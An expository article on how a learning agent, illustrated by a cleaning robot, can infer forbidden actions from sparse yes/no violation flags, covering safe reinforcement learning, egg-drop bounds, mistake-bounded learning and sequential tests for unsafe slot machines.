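# Learning What Is Forbidden from Sparse Yes/No Violation Flags

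## The problem of learning a boundary from yes/no flags

A cleaning robot vacuums a house for an owner who sometimes says "no" without explaining why. The robot may have rolled over an electrical cord, come too close to the stairs or sucked up an earring. The owner says the same word each time, and is silent for most of the afternoon. The robot has to learn the boundary between allowed and forbidden actions from this feedback. Bennett, Misra and Kallus (2022) use a robot like this as the running example in *Provable Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback*. They want it to avoid unsafe actions even while it is still learning, and to bother the owner as little as possible.

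People use flags because they can often recognise a violation without being able to write down the rule. Low, Gong and Kumar (2025), in *TraCeS*, give the example of a self-driving car that leaves its lane. An engineer can easily measure the time spent off-lane, but no fixed limit on it works, because a swerve that is fine at low speed round a pothole is unacceptable at high speed on a clear road. A person watching the drive can still say whether it stayed within bounds.

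### Terms and the standard model

A *constraint* is a rule that divides an agent's possible actions into permitted and forbidden, regardless of how much reward they earn. For example, a constraint may forbid a cleaning robot from crossing the top of the stairs, even if that route would clean the landing faster. A *violation* is an act or sequence of acts that the constraint forbids, whether or not anyone notices. A *flag* is a one-bit signal that a violation occurred, without a reason or a measure of severity. The opposite error to a violation is *over-caution*, refraining from something permitted, as when the robot avoids violations by never leaving its dock and so cleans nothing.

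A *policy* is the agent's way of choosing an act in each situation, and a *trajectory* is the sequence of situations and acts in one run, such as one afternoon's cleaning.

Researchers usually put these pieces together in a constrained Markov decision process. In situation $s$ the agent takes act $a$, earns a reward $R(s,a)$, incurs a cost $C(s,a)$, and moves to a new situation with probabilities that depend only on $s$ and $a$. It looks for the policy $\pi$ that solves

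$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t,a_t)\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t C(s_t,a_t)\Big]\le b.$$

The agent must maximise expected reward while keeping expected cost at or below a threshold $b$. The factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, gives later steps less weight. In the textbook version, the designer supplies $C$ and $b$ and the agent observes the cost at every step, but here the agent knows neither $C$ nor $b$.

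An agent can learn from yes/no flags where the boundary runs, but even unlimited flags could not recover $C$ and $b$ separately. Doubling every cost and the threshold leaves exactly the same trajectories within the limit, so the agent cannot learn the units of cost from the flags. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (Li, Ruan and Geng, 2026) therefore sets the threshold of its learned constraint to zero and lets the learned cost function account for the original threshold.

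The formula also bounds only the average, so individual runs can exceed the limit. With $b = 1$, a policy that has no violations on nine runs and nine on the tenth averages 0.9 violations per run and passes. Wachi, Hashimoto and Hashimoto (2024), in *Long-Term Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback*, object that this does not suit driving or medicine, where a single violation can be catastrophic. They require that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every step from now to the end of the run is safe. Bennett and colleagues are stricter still and allow no unsafe act at any point in training.

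### Rules that still fit the evidence

If safety varied at random from one situation to the next, no amount of feedback would help, since a flag in one place would carry no news about any other. A learner therefore has to start with a set of *candidate rules*, the constraints it considers possible before it sees any evidence. (Learning theory calls this the hypothesis class.)

Suppose the robot only has to avoid the stairs, and the candidate rules are "stay at least $z$ centimetres away", for $z$ from 1 to 100. The robot cleans at 80 cm and learns that this is permitted. It cleans at 30 cm and gets a flag. The rules that still fit are those with $z$ from 31 to 80, and they make up the *version space*. All fifty permit cleaning at 90 cm, and all fifty forbid it at 20 cm. From 31 to 79 cm, some permit it and others forbid it, so these distances form the *region of disagreement*. *Search Improves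 Label for Active Learning* (2016) gives the general form for thresholds on a line, where the remaining rules agree everywhere outside the range from the lowest remaining threshold to the highest.

*Activized Learning* (Hanneke, 2011) describes a family of algorithms that avoid wasted questions by asking only about situations in the region of disagreement, because the learner can infer the answer everywhere else. These inferences are reliable only if the true rule is among the candidates. If the owner minds the rug beside the stairs and distance is irrelevant, for example, the robot can narrow fifty rules to one and still be wrong. Bennett and colleagues' guarantee has the same condition, which they name as a major limitation.

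The *VC dimension* (after Vapnik and Chervonenkis) measures how rich a set of candidate rules is. It is the largest number of situations that the rules can label in every possible way. For the stairs it is 1, because the rules can label one distance either way but can't label two distances in every way. For example, some rule permits cleaning at 50 cm and another forbids it, but no rule permits 40 cm while forbidding 60 cm. Now suppose the owner forbids vacuuming during a nap whose start and end times are unknown. The VC dimension is then 2, because a nap can cover both of any two moments, neither, or either one alone, but no single nap can cover the first and last of three moments without covering the middle one.

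Hanneke analyzes both kinds of rule, and the step from 1 to 2 matters more than one might expect from such a small increase. For a threshold, the learner sorts the situations, asks about the middle one, discards the half whose verdicts the answer settles, and repeats. About 21 answers are enough to determine the verdicts on about a million situations.

For an interval, the learner cannot begin this halving until it has sampled a forbidden moment. If naps take up a share $w$ of the day, a learner that samples moments at random needs about $\frac{1}{w}\ln\frac{1}{\varepsilon}$ of them to hit a nap with probability $1-\varepsilon$. With $w$ at 1% and a 95% chance of success, it needs about 300 observations, nearly all of them unflagged. Two quick halving searches then find the start and the end. If the owner never naps, the guess "everything is permitted" is correct, but no finite number of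 labels can verify it. The number of labels needed therefore depends on how rare the forbidden region is, separately from how rich the set of candidate rules is.

### What a number would add

Suppose the owner gave the robot a comfort reading instead of a yes/no answer, such as 50 when it is 80 cm from the stairs and 40 when it is 70 cm away. If the robot knows that comfort falls in a straight line as it gets closer, it can work out that comfort reaches zero at 30 cm, and so find the boundary without going near it. With yes/no answers at the same two distances, the robot would learn only that both are permitted.

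Bennett and colleagues illustrate the same point with a halfspace, a rule under which everything on one side of a cut is safe and everything on the other side is unsafe. On a single line, the cut is a point. The learner has seen one cluster of safe situations and, some way off, one cluster of unsafe ones. With yes/no labels, a cut anywhere in the gap between the clusters fits the data, so the whole gap stays uncertain. With numeric readings whose average follows a straight line, the uncertain region (at 95% confidence) shrinks to a much narrower strip around zero, even though the numeric readings in the illustration contain noise and the yes/no labels do not. This result depends heavily on the straight-line assumption. If comfort stayed at 50 and then fell suddenly, extrapolation would mislead the robot.

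A yes/no label on a run also hides how far the run exceeded the limit. Li and colleagues argue that this can make an agent dangerous when the constraint bounds an average cost. Costs in these problems tend to have a heavy tail because one failure leads to others. For example, a robot that has just hit an obstacle is more likely to fail again moments later. The Bradley–Terry model, a popular way to infer costs from human judgements, converts the difference in cost between two trajectories into the probability that a person prefers one of them. Li and colleagues find that it can rank trajectories well but still spread the costs too symmetrically, which underestimates the average. The agent can then exceed the limit even though its estimated average cost is within it. Their remedy pushes the estimated cost of unsafe runs above the threshold by a margin. This helps, but the designer has to base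 the margin on an assumption about severity, because the safe/unsafe label doesn't record it.

### How flags differ

Two learners can both receive "one-bit feedback" and face quite different problems. Four differences matter most.

Papers differ in whether the flag applies to a single step or to a whole run. Bennett and colleagues and Wachi and colleagues both assume a flag for each action in each situation. Low and colleagues assume one flag for a whole run, or for the part of it up to some checkpoint. If a run is clean at step 20 and in violation at step 40, the first violation happened somewhere in steps 21 to 40, but the flags don't show which step. Working out which step caused the flag is called *credit assignment*.

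The timing of feedback matters at least as much. Wachi and colleagues' agent gets feedback only after it acts, so it can learn directly that an act is forbidden only by committing the violation. Bennett and colleagues give their agent a *labeller*, a person or program that labels a given act as permitted or forbidden on request. Between runs, the agent can ask about any act in a situation it has already seen, so it can learn that the act is forbidden without committing a violation. It cannot ask about situations it has never seen, because a situation may be something like a camera image, and the agent has no list of all possible images in advance.

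Flags also vary in reliability. Bennett and colleagues assume the labeller is always right, while Wachi and colleagues allow random noise in the feedback. In some settings, real violations often go unflagged.

Finally, the evidence may come from watching other people act. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (Papadopoulos and Vouros, 2026) studies an agent that watches others carry out a task safely and sees the rewards, but neither the constraints nor the costs. The learner commits no violations by watching, but what it sees is hard to interpret, because an owner who never vacuums behind the sofa may think it forbidden or may not bother. The paper describes a trade-off between conservatism and following high-reward trajectories that may contain unsafe steps.

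Silence is therefore ambiguous. When the robot hears nothing, the act may have been permitted, or the owner may have been in another room. If the constraint limits a total, as in the formula above, a step that draws no flag can still use up most of the allowance, so that a harmless-looking next step triggers one. And a robot that keeps well away from the stairs hears nothing whatever the rule is, so flags can't teach it that it is being too cautious.

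### How much a rare flag can carry

Information theory gives a lower limit on the number of observations that any method needs. It measures information in bits, where one bit is the information in the answer to a yes/no question whose two answers are equally likely. Sutera (2019), in *Information theory and coding*, gives the example of a guessing game in which six questions, each halving the possibilities, identify any whole number from 0 to 63. A learner needs $\log_2 100$, or about 6.6 bits, to identify which of 100 equally likely boundaries is correct.

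A flag that fires with probability $p$ carries on average at most

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits. *Rollout Pass-Rate Control* (2026), which applies this formula to yes/no rewards in training, shows that it peaks at 1 bit when $p$ is one half and falls to about 0.54 bits when one outcome in eight differs from the rest. At 1% it gives about 0.08 bits. Dividing 6.6 by 0.08 gives a floor of some 80 observations on average. The same sum for other flag rates, assuming that the rate stays constant and that every violation raises a flag, comes out as follows.

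| How often the flag fires | Bits per observation, at most | Observations needed, at least | Expected violations among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 | 6.6 | 3.3 |
| 10% | 0.47 | 14 | 1.4 |
| 1% | 0.08 | 82 | 0.8 |
| 0.1% | 0.01 | about 580 | 0.6 |

The last two columns move in opposite directions because an agent has to break the rule more often to learn from fewer observations. Rare flags make learning slow, but it need not require many violations, because almost all the information is in the flag itself. When 1% of observations are flagged, a flag carries 6.6 bits and an unflagged observation carries about 0.014.

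Sutera's second game is the extreme case. A player searches for a submarine in a grid of 64 squares, one square at a time, and scores at most one hit. A miss on the first shot gives 0.023 bits of information, while a hit gives all six. The search takes about 32 shots on average, but questions that each halve the remaining squares would find the submarine in six.

These figures are lower bounds, and a real learner can do much worse. If the robot spends a thousand afternoons three metres from the stairs, it learns nothing about a rule that starts at one metre or less. Unpredictable labels can also be uninformative. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) proves this for a labeller whose answers depend only weakly on what the learner wants to know. If the owner decides each answer by tossing a coin, the answer has one full bit of unpredictability but carries no information about the rule.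 When the answers depend weakly on the rule, the information is roughly proportional to the square of that dependence, so halving the owner's attention leaves about a quarter of the information.

The amount of evidence needed can therefore be measured in three ways. One can count violations, which are the agent's forbidden acts, flagged or not. One can count observations, which are all the acts or runs whose outcome the agent sees, including those that raise no flag. Or one can count the questions the agent asks a labeller. A small number on one count doesn't imply a small number on the others. With a reliable labeller, the robot could find the boundary among 100 possible distances from the stairs in at most seven questions, without any violations. If it instead tested the same seven distances by driving to them, it would break the rule about three times on average.

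## One hidden limit and a fixed allowance of violations

Suppose the cleaning robot's motor has 100 power settings. The owner finds every setting above some limit too loud and says "no" whenever the robot exceeds it, but never says what the limit is. It could be anything from 0 (no vacuuming at all) to 100. A halving search would find the limit in at most seven tests, but if the limit were 0, every test would be a violation. How many tests does the robot need to find the limit if the owner will tolerate at most $k$ violations?

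Mathematicians know this as the egg-dropping puzzle. Cao, Chen and Miller (2025), in *Egg Drop Problems*, trace it to a puzzle book that asks for the highest floor of a 36-storey building from which an egg survives a fall. The solver has two eggs and wants the smallest number of drops that guarantees finding that floor. A fall either breaks an egg or leaves it undamaged, and only unbroken eggs can be dropped again. An egg that breaks at one floor would also break at every higher floor. Each drop corresponds to a test, and each egg to a violation that the owner will tolerate.

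These assumptions make the learner's task easier because the limit stays fixed and the flag is always correct. In the puzzle, all violations also count equally, so exceeding the limit by fifty settings is no worse than exceeding it by one.

### How far a number of tests can reach

Let $L(d,k)$ be the largest number of levels that a learner can settle with $d$ tests and at most $k$ violations. Suppose it tests level $x$ first. If it gets a flag, the limit lies among the $x-1$ levels below, and the learner has $d-1$ tests and $k-1$ violations left to find it. If it gets no flag, it can turn to the levels above $x$ with $d-1$ tests and all $k$ violations. The best choice of $x$ makes both parts as large as the learner could still handle, which gives

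$$L(d,k)=L(d-1,k-1)+1+L(d-1,k),\qquad L(0,k)=L(d,0)=0.$$

Boardman (2004), in *The Egg-Drop Numbers*, derives this recurrence and shows that its solution is

$$L(d,k)=\sum_{i=1}^{k}\binom{d}{i}.$$

He also gives a counting argument that explains the binomials. A test counts as 1 if it draws a flag and 0 if it doesn't, and any unused tests count as 0. Each possible history is then a string of $d$ digits with at most $k$ ones, and there are $\binom{d}{i}$ strings with exactly $i$ ones. Each string with at least one 1 corresponds to a different lowest forbidden level, and the string of all zeros corresponds to the case where every level is permitted.

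To find the number of tests for 100 levels, one looks for the smallest $d$ with $L(d,k)\ge 100$.

| Violations the owner tolerates | Tests needed | Levels that one test fewer would settle | Levels that this many tests settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 99 | 100 |
| 2 | 14 | 91 | 105 |
| 3 | 9 | 92 | 129 |
| 4 | 8 | 98 | 162 |
| 5 | 7 | 62 | 119 |
| 6 or more | 7 | 63 | 126 or 127 |

Allowing a second violation saves 86 tests, a third saves five more, and a fourth and fifth save one each. Allowing more than five saves no more tests, because there are 101 possible limits and each test has two outcomes, so no strategy can guarantee an answer in fewer than $\lceil\log_2 101\rceil = 7$ tests. Papadopoulos (2026) notes the general form of this bound in *An O(log N) Time Algorithm for the Generalized Egg Dropping Problem*.

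The savings are much larger on a longer scale. Papadopoulos proves that the number of tests for $N$ levels is within $k$ of $(N\cdot k!)^{1/k}$, as long as the allowance is small enough to affect the number of tests. For a billion levels, a learner allowed one violation needs a billion tests, a learner allowed five needs 166, and a learner with no cap needs 30.

### The strategy with two violations

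Once the robot has only one violation left, it has to go up one setting at a time from the highest setting it knows is permitted. If it skipped a setting and then got a flag, it couldn't tell whether the skipped setting was permitted, and it would have no violations left to use to find out.

With two violations, the robot can take larger steps until the first flag. It starts at setting 14. If the owner says "no", the robot tries 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 13, for a total of at most 14 tests. If the owner is silent, the robot has 13 tests left, so it moves up 13 settings, to 27. A flag there would leave settings 15 to 26, and trying all twelve would again bring the total to 14. Each later step is one setting shorter because the robot has used one more test, so it continues to 39, 50, 60, 69, 77, 84, 90, 95, 99 and finally 100.

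Suppose the limit is 44. The robot tries 14, 27 and 39 without a violation, then commits its first at 50. It drops to 40 and moves up one setting at a time until it commits its second at 45. That makes ten tests and two violations.

This strategy usually uses its full allowance of two violations. Of the 101 possible limits, 88 lead to two violations, 12 lead to one, and only a limit of 100 leads to none. Fourteen tests are enough to search 105 levels, and the robot has only 100, so it could start as low as setting 9 and still finish within 14 tests. That would make its first violation milder if the limit is very low.

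### No allowance at all

With $k=0$ the formula gives zero levels for any number of tests. However many permitted settings the robot has tried, the next one up may be forbidden, and the robot can only find out by risking a violation. If the robot starts out knowing that setting 20 is permitted, it can run at 20 or below forever without learning whether 21 is.

*Online Learning with Unknown Constraints* (2024) proves a more general version of this. It considers a learner that starts within a set of safe acts and must stay safe in every round. If the learner could not work out that any other act is safe, even knowing the exact value of the constraint function for every act in the set, it can never leave the set. If the best act lies outside the set, the learner's losses grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

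Learners that do expand a safe set therefore start with extra information. *A computationally lightweight safe learning algorithm* (2023) assumes that the learner initially knows some safe settings, even if they are useless, such as ones that barely move a robot arm. It also assumes a limit on how fast the constraint function can change. Suppose a setting is safe when its reading is above zero, the current reading is 20, and the reading can fall by at most 2 from one setting to the next. The next nine settings are then certain to be safe, so the learner can move to one of them and take a new reading. The limit on the rate of change is no help without such readings, so a robot that receives only "no" or silence can't use this method.

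*Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) groups research on safe exploration by the assumption each approach uses to avoid having the agent try a catastrophic act. Some work assumes that the agent knows the constraint fully in advance. Other work gives the agent a fallback action that is always safe, but the papers that achieve zero violations this way generally also require knowing how far within the limit the fallback stays. Still other work lets the agent ask a labeller before it acts.

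### From levels to any finite set of rules

Many rules, unlike the settings of a motor, don't come in an order. *Learning Quickly When Irrelevant Attributes Abound* (Littlestone, 1988) studies a learner with any finite set of candidate rules $H$, one of which is true. The learner doesn't choose what to test. Situations arrive one at a time, possibly in the worst order for the learner. It predicts "permitted" or "forbidden" for each one and is then told the correct answer.

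The *halving algorithm* predicts the label that most rules in the version space assign. Suppose setting 40 comes first. Of the 101 possible limits, 61 permit it and 40 forbid it, so the learner predicts "permitted". If that is wrong, only the 40 rules that forbade it remain. Every mistake removes at least half of the remaining rules, and the true rule always survives, so the learner makes at most $\log_2|H|$ mistakes, which is six for 101 rules. The bound holds however many situations arrive, but it doesn't restrict when the mistakes happen, so the sixth could follow years of correct predictions.

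Each of these six mistakes is a violation if the learner wrongly predicts "permitted" and acts on it, or over-caution if it wrongly predicts "forbidden". The bound counts both kinds together because the proof relies only on the majority being wrong, whichever way it voted. In the worst case, all six are violations.

The proof also assumes that the learner sees the correct answer after every prediction, including when it refrains from acting. The bound doesn't apply to an agent that gets feedback only when it acts, because such an agent eliminates no rules when it refrains.

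A learner can make fewer mistakes if it can answer "I don't know". In *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions*, by Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum, the learner still sees the true answer after each "I don't know", so in practice someone else has to handle the case. A learner that is allowed no mistakes has to say "I don't know" whenever the remaining rules disagree. Each true answer may eliminate only one rule, so the learner may need to say "I don't know" $|H|-1$ times.

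With one mistake allowed, the learner follows the majority of the remaining rules if fewer than $\sqrt{|H|}$ disagree, and otherwise says "I don't know". Each "I don't know" removes at least $\sqrt{|H|}$ rules, so there are at most $\sqrt{|H|}$ of them before the mistake. After the mistake, fewer than $\sqrt{|H|}$ rules remain, and each further "I don't know" removes at least one. For the 101 possible motor limits, this cuts the maximum number of "I don't know" answers from 100 to about 20. With $k$ mistakes allowed, the bound is $(k+1)|H|^{1/(k+1)}$.

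Sayedi and colleagues point out that this is the egg puzzle again, with $k+1$ eggs for $k$ mistakes. The extra egg is the last one, which the solver uses to test floors one at a time from the bottom up, just as a learner with no mistakes left eliminates one rule at a time.

### The Littlestone dimension

The number of possible rules can be a poor guide to the number of mistakes. Suppose the owner forbids the robot to touch exactly one of the 1,024 objects in the house. The halving bound is ten mistakes, but the robot can learn the rule with only one by treating every object as permitted until it hears "no". If it is allowed no mistakes, it may have to say "I don't know" 1,023 times.

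The *Littlestone dimension* gives the exact number. It is the largest number of mistakes that an opponent can force on any learner by picking each situation after seeing the learner's earlier answers and declaring every answer wrong. At least one candidate rule must still fit everything the opponent has declared. The dimension is 1 for the single forbidden object. It is 6 for the 101 motor limits because the opponent can keep picking a setting near the middle of the remaining range.

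Littlestone proves that a learner can always keep its mistakes within this number. For each possible answer, the learner works out the Littlestone dimension of the rules that would remain if that answer were true, and it predicts the answer with the larger dimension. Each mistake then lowers the dimension of the remaining rules by at least one.

The VC dimension also depends on which labels the rules allow, but it uses situations fixed in advance. The Littlestone dimension allows an opponent to react to the learner, so it is never smaller than the VC dimension and can be much larger. A limit on an ordered scale always has VC dimension 1, while its Littlestone dimension grows with the number of levels. Sutherland and Hu (2025) show in *Online Learning* that the Littlestone dimension is infinite if the limit can be any real number between 0 and 1, because the opponent can always choose another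 midpoint. In practice, this matters only if situations keep landing closer and closer to the limit.

Zhang and Chaudhuri (2016), in *The Extended Littlestone's Dimension for Learning with Mistakes and Abstentions*, extend the idea to a learner that can say "I don't know" and has a fixed allowance of mistakes. For limits on an ordered scale, they get the same sum of binomials as in the egg puzzle. They also show that the gradual tradeoff between mistakes and "I don't know" answers can disappear. Suppose there are infinitely many objects and the owner forbids any set of at most three. A learner that may make three mistakes can treat every object as permitted until it is flagged. If it may make only two, no finite number of "I don't know" answers is enough. Unlike a flag on an ordered scale, which settles the verdict on every higher level, a flag on one of these objects gives no information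 about which others are forbidden.

### Several limits at once

Suppose the owner also objects to settings that are too weak to clean properly, so that the permitted settings form an interval. Daga and Ramu (2026), in *How many mistakes does it take to learn an interval?*, work out the exact Littlestone dimension of this problem, which had been known only up to constant factors. The dimension is roughly twice that of a single limit. For 100 settings, their formula gives 11 mistakes, compared with 6 for one limit. The obvious method is to wait for the first permitted setting, then search for each end separately. For about half of all scale lengths below 100,000, an opponent can force this method to make one more mistake than necessary, but never two more. For a box-shaped region with a lower and an upper limit on each of $d$ quantities, the number of mistakes is proportional to $d\log n$,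 according to earlier work that Daga and Ramu cite, where $n$ is the number of levels of each quantity.

With a small allowance of violations, several limits are harder to find than one. Suppose the robot has 100 driving speeds as well as 100 power settings, with a separate limit on each. The permitted combinations form a rectangle, and a flag doesn't show which limit the robot exceeded. Cao and colleagues show that one egg (one allowed violation) isn't enough to find both limits, since it can find only one side of the rectangle. With two, the robot has to go up one level at a time along each side, which takes up to 200 tests. In general, $d$ independent limits require an allowance of at least $d$ violations. If the owner tolerates four violations, the robot can use the 14-test strategy on each limit in turn while keeping the other quantity at a level it knows to be safe, so it needs at most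 28 tests.

Cao and colleagues also give a formula for three or more eggs, but its bound is too low. For three eggs and a 100-by-100 rectangle, it gives at most 29 drops. Yet 29 drops with at most three breakages have only 4,090 possible histories, too few to tell 10,000 corners apart. The error is in the strategy of moving up both sides at once. When an egg breaks, the solver concludes that both limits lie just below that point, but a break shows only that at least one of them does.

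The count depends on the number of separate limits, which can be smaller than the number of quantities. If the owner minds only the total noise, and each step of speed adds as much noise as each step of power, the robot faces a single limit on a scale of 200 levels. Two violations and 20 tests are then enough, compared with 200 tests for two separate limits. But the robot has to know in advance how the noise from a step of speed compares with the noise from a step of power. Cao and colleagues show that when it doesn't know this, one allowed violation is again too few.

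## Damage that shows only some of the time

In the egg puzzle, every violation draws a flag. Suppose instead that the owner notices each violation with probability 0.1 and never objects to a permitted act. The chance that $n$ violations all go unnoticed is $0.9^n$, which first drops below 5% at $n=29$. To be 95% sure of drawing at least one flag from a forbidden act, a robot therefore has to commit it 29 times. If the owner notices only one violation in a hundred, the number rises to 299.

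Each silent trial should raise the robot's belief that the act is permitted, but only a little. If the robot starts with probability $p$ that the act is permitted, and a forbidden act draws a flag with probability $q$, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{permitted}\mid n\text{ silent trials})=\frac{p}{p+(1-p)(1-q)^n}.$$

With $q=0.1$, the belief rises as follows.

| Silent trials | Starting belief 50% | Starting belief 10% |
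|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53% | 11% |
| 10 | 74% | 24% |
| 29 | 96% | 70% |
| 49 | 99% | 95% |

A robot that initially suspects the act needs 49 silent trials to reach 95% confidence. One would settle the matter if every violation raised a flag. The formula also assumes that the owner's lapses are independent. If the owner slept all afternoon, 29 silent trials that afternoon provide no evidence.

Unreliable flags make a halving search commit many more violations. A search over 100 motor settings tests about three forbidden settings on average. If the robot repeats each test until it gets a "no" or has had 29 tests without one, it commits nearly ten violations at each forbidden setting, or about 30 in total. It also has about a one in seven chance of accepting a forbidden setting and finding the wrong limit.

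### Discarding at the first sign of damage

Castellano, Bazerque and Mallada (2020), in *Learning to be safe, in finite time*, study a player with a row of slot machines, some of which are defective. Each pull of machine $a$ causes visible damage with a fixed probability $\mu_a$ that the player doesn't know. The strictest version of the problem forbids every machine that can cause damage. Every pull of such a machine is a violation, but only the pulls that cause damage produce a flag.

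The player picks at random among the remaining machines and discards a machine the first time it causes damage. The player therefore never discards a harmless machine. A defective machine lasts $1/\mu_a$ pulls on average, so the expected number of violations is at most the sum of $1/\mu_a$ over the defective machines, however long the player continues.

The total stays finite because the player never declares a machine safe. A robot that cleared every act after 29 trials without a flag, and then stopped checking for flags, would clear about one forbidden act in twenty and could go on committing it forever. The player keeps watching every machine and so eventually detects each defective one, but never knows when they have found the last.

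Finding all the defective machines takes far more pulls than the count of violations suggests. Castellano, Min and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty*, analyse the waiting time. If $M$ of $K$ machines are defective, each with damage rate $\mu$, and the player picks uniformly at random, the expected number of pulls is

$$\frac{1}{\mu}\sum_{i=0}^{M-1}\frac{K-i}{M-i}.$$

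The paper's simplified version of this sum, which uses a logarithm, is too low. With 100 machines, ten of them defective at a rate of 0.1, the player needs about 2,740 pulls, only 100 of them violations. The last defective machine accounts for 910 of the pulls because by then it is one of 91 machines left.

### When some damage is acceptable

Real machines sometimes fail even when they are good enough to use. In the relaxed version of the problem, a machine is acceptable if its damage rate is at most $\mu$, such as 10%. A single failure no longer proves that a machine is unacceptable, so the player has to judge whether it fails too often. The same approach would suit an owner who sometimes says "no" by mistake, as long as these mistakes are rarer than flags for real violations.

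Castellano and colleagues adapt the *sequential probability ratio test*, which Abraham Wald published in 1945. For each machine, the player keeps a score that compares how well two damage rates, the limit $\mu$ and a lower rate $\mu-\varepsilon$, explain the machine's record. The gap $\varepsilon$ is the *slack*. In one of their examples the limit is 10% and the slack is 2 percentage points, so the test compares 10% with 8%.

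Every score starts at zero. A pull that causes damage adds $\ln(0.10/0.08)$, or about 0.223, because damage is more likely at the higher rate. A silent pull adds $\ln(0.90/0.92)$, or about $-0.022$, so one damaging pull offsets about ten silent ones. The player discards the machine when its score reaches $\ln(1/\alpha)$, where $\alpha$ is the tolerated chance of discarding a good machine. With $\alpha$ at 5%, the threshold is about 3.

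The three machines in the example each have a true damage rate of 20%. Their scores rise by about 0.027 per pull on average, so each should last between 111 and 119 pulls before the test discards it, with visible damage on about 23 of them. In the simulation, the test discards all three. The score of a machine with a damage rate of 8% falls by about 0.002 per pull on average. It can still reach the threshold through a run of bad luck, but the chance that it ever does is at most 5%.

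That 5% follows from the test's threshold for discarding a machine. The player discards a machine only after seeing a record that is at least $1/\alpha$ times as probable at rate $\mu$ as at rate $\mu-\varepsilon$. The probabilities of all such records add up to at most 1 at rate $\mu$, so they add up to at most $\alpha$ at rate $\mu-\varepsilon$. The player can keep checking the score after every pull forever without raising this risk.

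The expected number of pulls of an unacceptable machine is finite because its score drifts upwards and the player discards it once the score hits the threshold. Castellano and colleagues contrast this with the usual slot-machine problem, where the player wants the machine with the highest payout and so has to keep returning to inferior machines, without limit, to make sure that they are inferior. In their problem, the player doesn't need to know how bad a machine is or which one is best.

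Their bound on the expected pulls of one unacceptable machine is $1+\ln(1/\alpha)/\mathrm{kl}$, where $\mathrm{kl}$ is the average rise in score per pull for a machine exactly at the limit:

$$\mathrm{kl}=\mu\ln\frac{\mu}{\mu-\varepsilon}+(1-\mu)\ln\frac{1-\mu}{1-\mu+\varepsilon}.$$

This bound is too low. Suppose the limit is 10% and the lower rate is one in a million. With $\alpha$ at 5% the formula gives fewer than four pulls, but the test can't end before the first damage, which takes ten pulls on average at a rate of 10%. The proof treats the final pull as a typical one, although the test can only end on a pull that causes damage. Allowing for that gives

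$$\mathbb{E}[\text{pulls}]\le\frac{\ln(1/\alpha)+\ln\frac{\mu}{\mu-\varepsilon}}{\mathrm{kl}},$$

which is still finite, so the main conclusion survives.

### The cost in good machines

The larger simulations in both papers use 1,000 machines with damage rates drawn uniformly between 0 and 20%, and a limit of 10%, so about half the machines are acceptable. Castellano and colleagues average 16 runs for each setting. The number of unsafe pulls rises, then levels off as the algorithm discards the last unacceptable machines. A larger slack or $\alpha$ lowers that total but discards more good machines.

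The guarantee on good machines covers only those with damage rates at or below $\mu-\varepsilon$. The test will eventually discard some acceptable machines with rates above that. With a slack of 5 points, the score drifts upwards for any machine with a damage rate above 7.2%, so the test will eventually discard every machine between 7.2% and 10%. For these 1,000 machines, with $\alpha$ at 10%, the corrected formula gives the following trade-off.

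| Slack | Expected pulls of an unacceptable machine, at most | Average over all unacceptable machines | Acceptable machines certain to go eventually |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 145 | 47–61 | 28% |
| 2 points | 997 | 222–244 | 10% |
| 1 point | 4,073 | 599–627 | 5% |

Saving most of the good machines near the limit causes about ten times as many violations. Lowering $\alpha$ causes a much smaller increase. Going from 10% to 1% cuts the tolerated chance of a wrong discard by a factor of ten but only doubles the threshold, so it at most doubles the expected number of pulls.

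### Carrying a flag back to earlier choices

A pull of a slot machine has no effect on the next pull. A cleaning robot's choices do have later effects, and by the time damage shows, the mistake may lie several steps back. Castellano and colleagues (in the 2021 paper) handle this with a table that has one entry for each pair of a situation and an act. An entry of 0 means that the pair may be safe, and $-\infty$ means that no later choice can rule out damage. Every entry starts at 0. When the robot takes act $a$ in situation $s$, arrives in situation $s'$ and observes damage $d$ (1 if it shows, otherwise 0), it updates

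$$B(s,a)\leftarrow B(s,a)+\ln(1-d)+\max_{a'}B(s',a').$$

Damage makes the second term $-\infty$. The third term is $-\infty$ only when the robot has already marked every act in the new situation. The robot therefore marks any pair that causes damage directly or leads to such a situation.

Suppose a polished floor slopes down from the landing to the brink of the stairs. Once the robot is on the slope, it slides to the brink and falls, whether it brakes or turns at either place. It can avoid the fall only by staying off the slope. After the first fall the robot marks braking at the brink, and after the second it marks turning there. On its third trip, it slides to a brink where it has marked every act, so it marks its last act on the slope before it falls again. On the fourth trip it marks the other act on the slope, and on the fifth it marks the step from the landing onto the slope. After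 five falls, the robot never leaves the landing in that direction again.

Castellano and colleagues' count of violations, which they call *exposure*, includes every doomed step. Each trip has three, so the five falls make 15. If the landing led straight to the brink, the robot would need only three falls with two doomed steps each, for a total of six. A longer delay between mistake and damage therefore adds trips and puts more doomed steps in each one. A robot that kept a record of its old moves and rechecked them after every fall could learn the same lesson from as few as two falls.

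The general bound has the same form. The expected number of samples needed to mark every unsafe pair, and hence the exposure, grows at most in proportion to $(L+1)\,|S||A|/\rho$ times a logarithmic factor, where $L$ is the longest delay in steps, $|S||A|$ is the number of situation–act pairs, and $\rho$ is the smallest probability of any transition that can happen. The paper calls this a trade-off between delay and exposure, but the delay is a property of the environment, and both bounds get worse as it grows. The proof also assumes the learner can sample any pair at will, as in a simulator, whereas a real robot has to travel to the top of the stairs to find out what happens there.

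The paper's experiment drops that assumption. A simulated robot moves through a square room with an obstacle in the middle, and damage occurs when it hits the obstacle or a wall. The robot fills in the table's roughly 28,000 entries over two million episodes of random movement. Castellano and colleagues then train two agents to reach a goal. The agent with the table reaches it in all 100 test runs at every stage of training shown, while an ordinary agent reaches it in 49 of 100 after 20,000 episodes and again after 50,000. The comparison leaves out the two million episodes spent on the table, and every mark in the table traces back to a collision. The agent with the table stays further from the obstacle than it has to.

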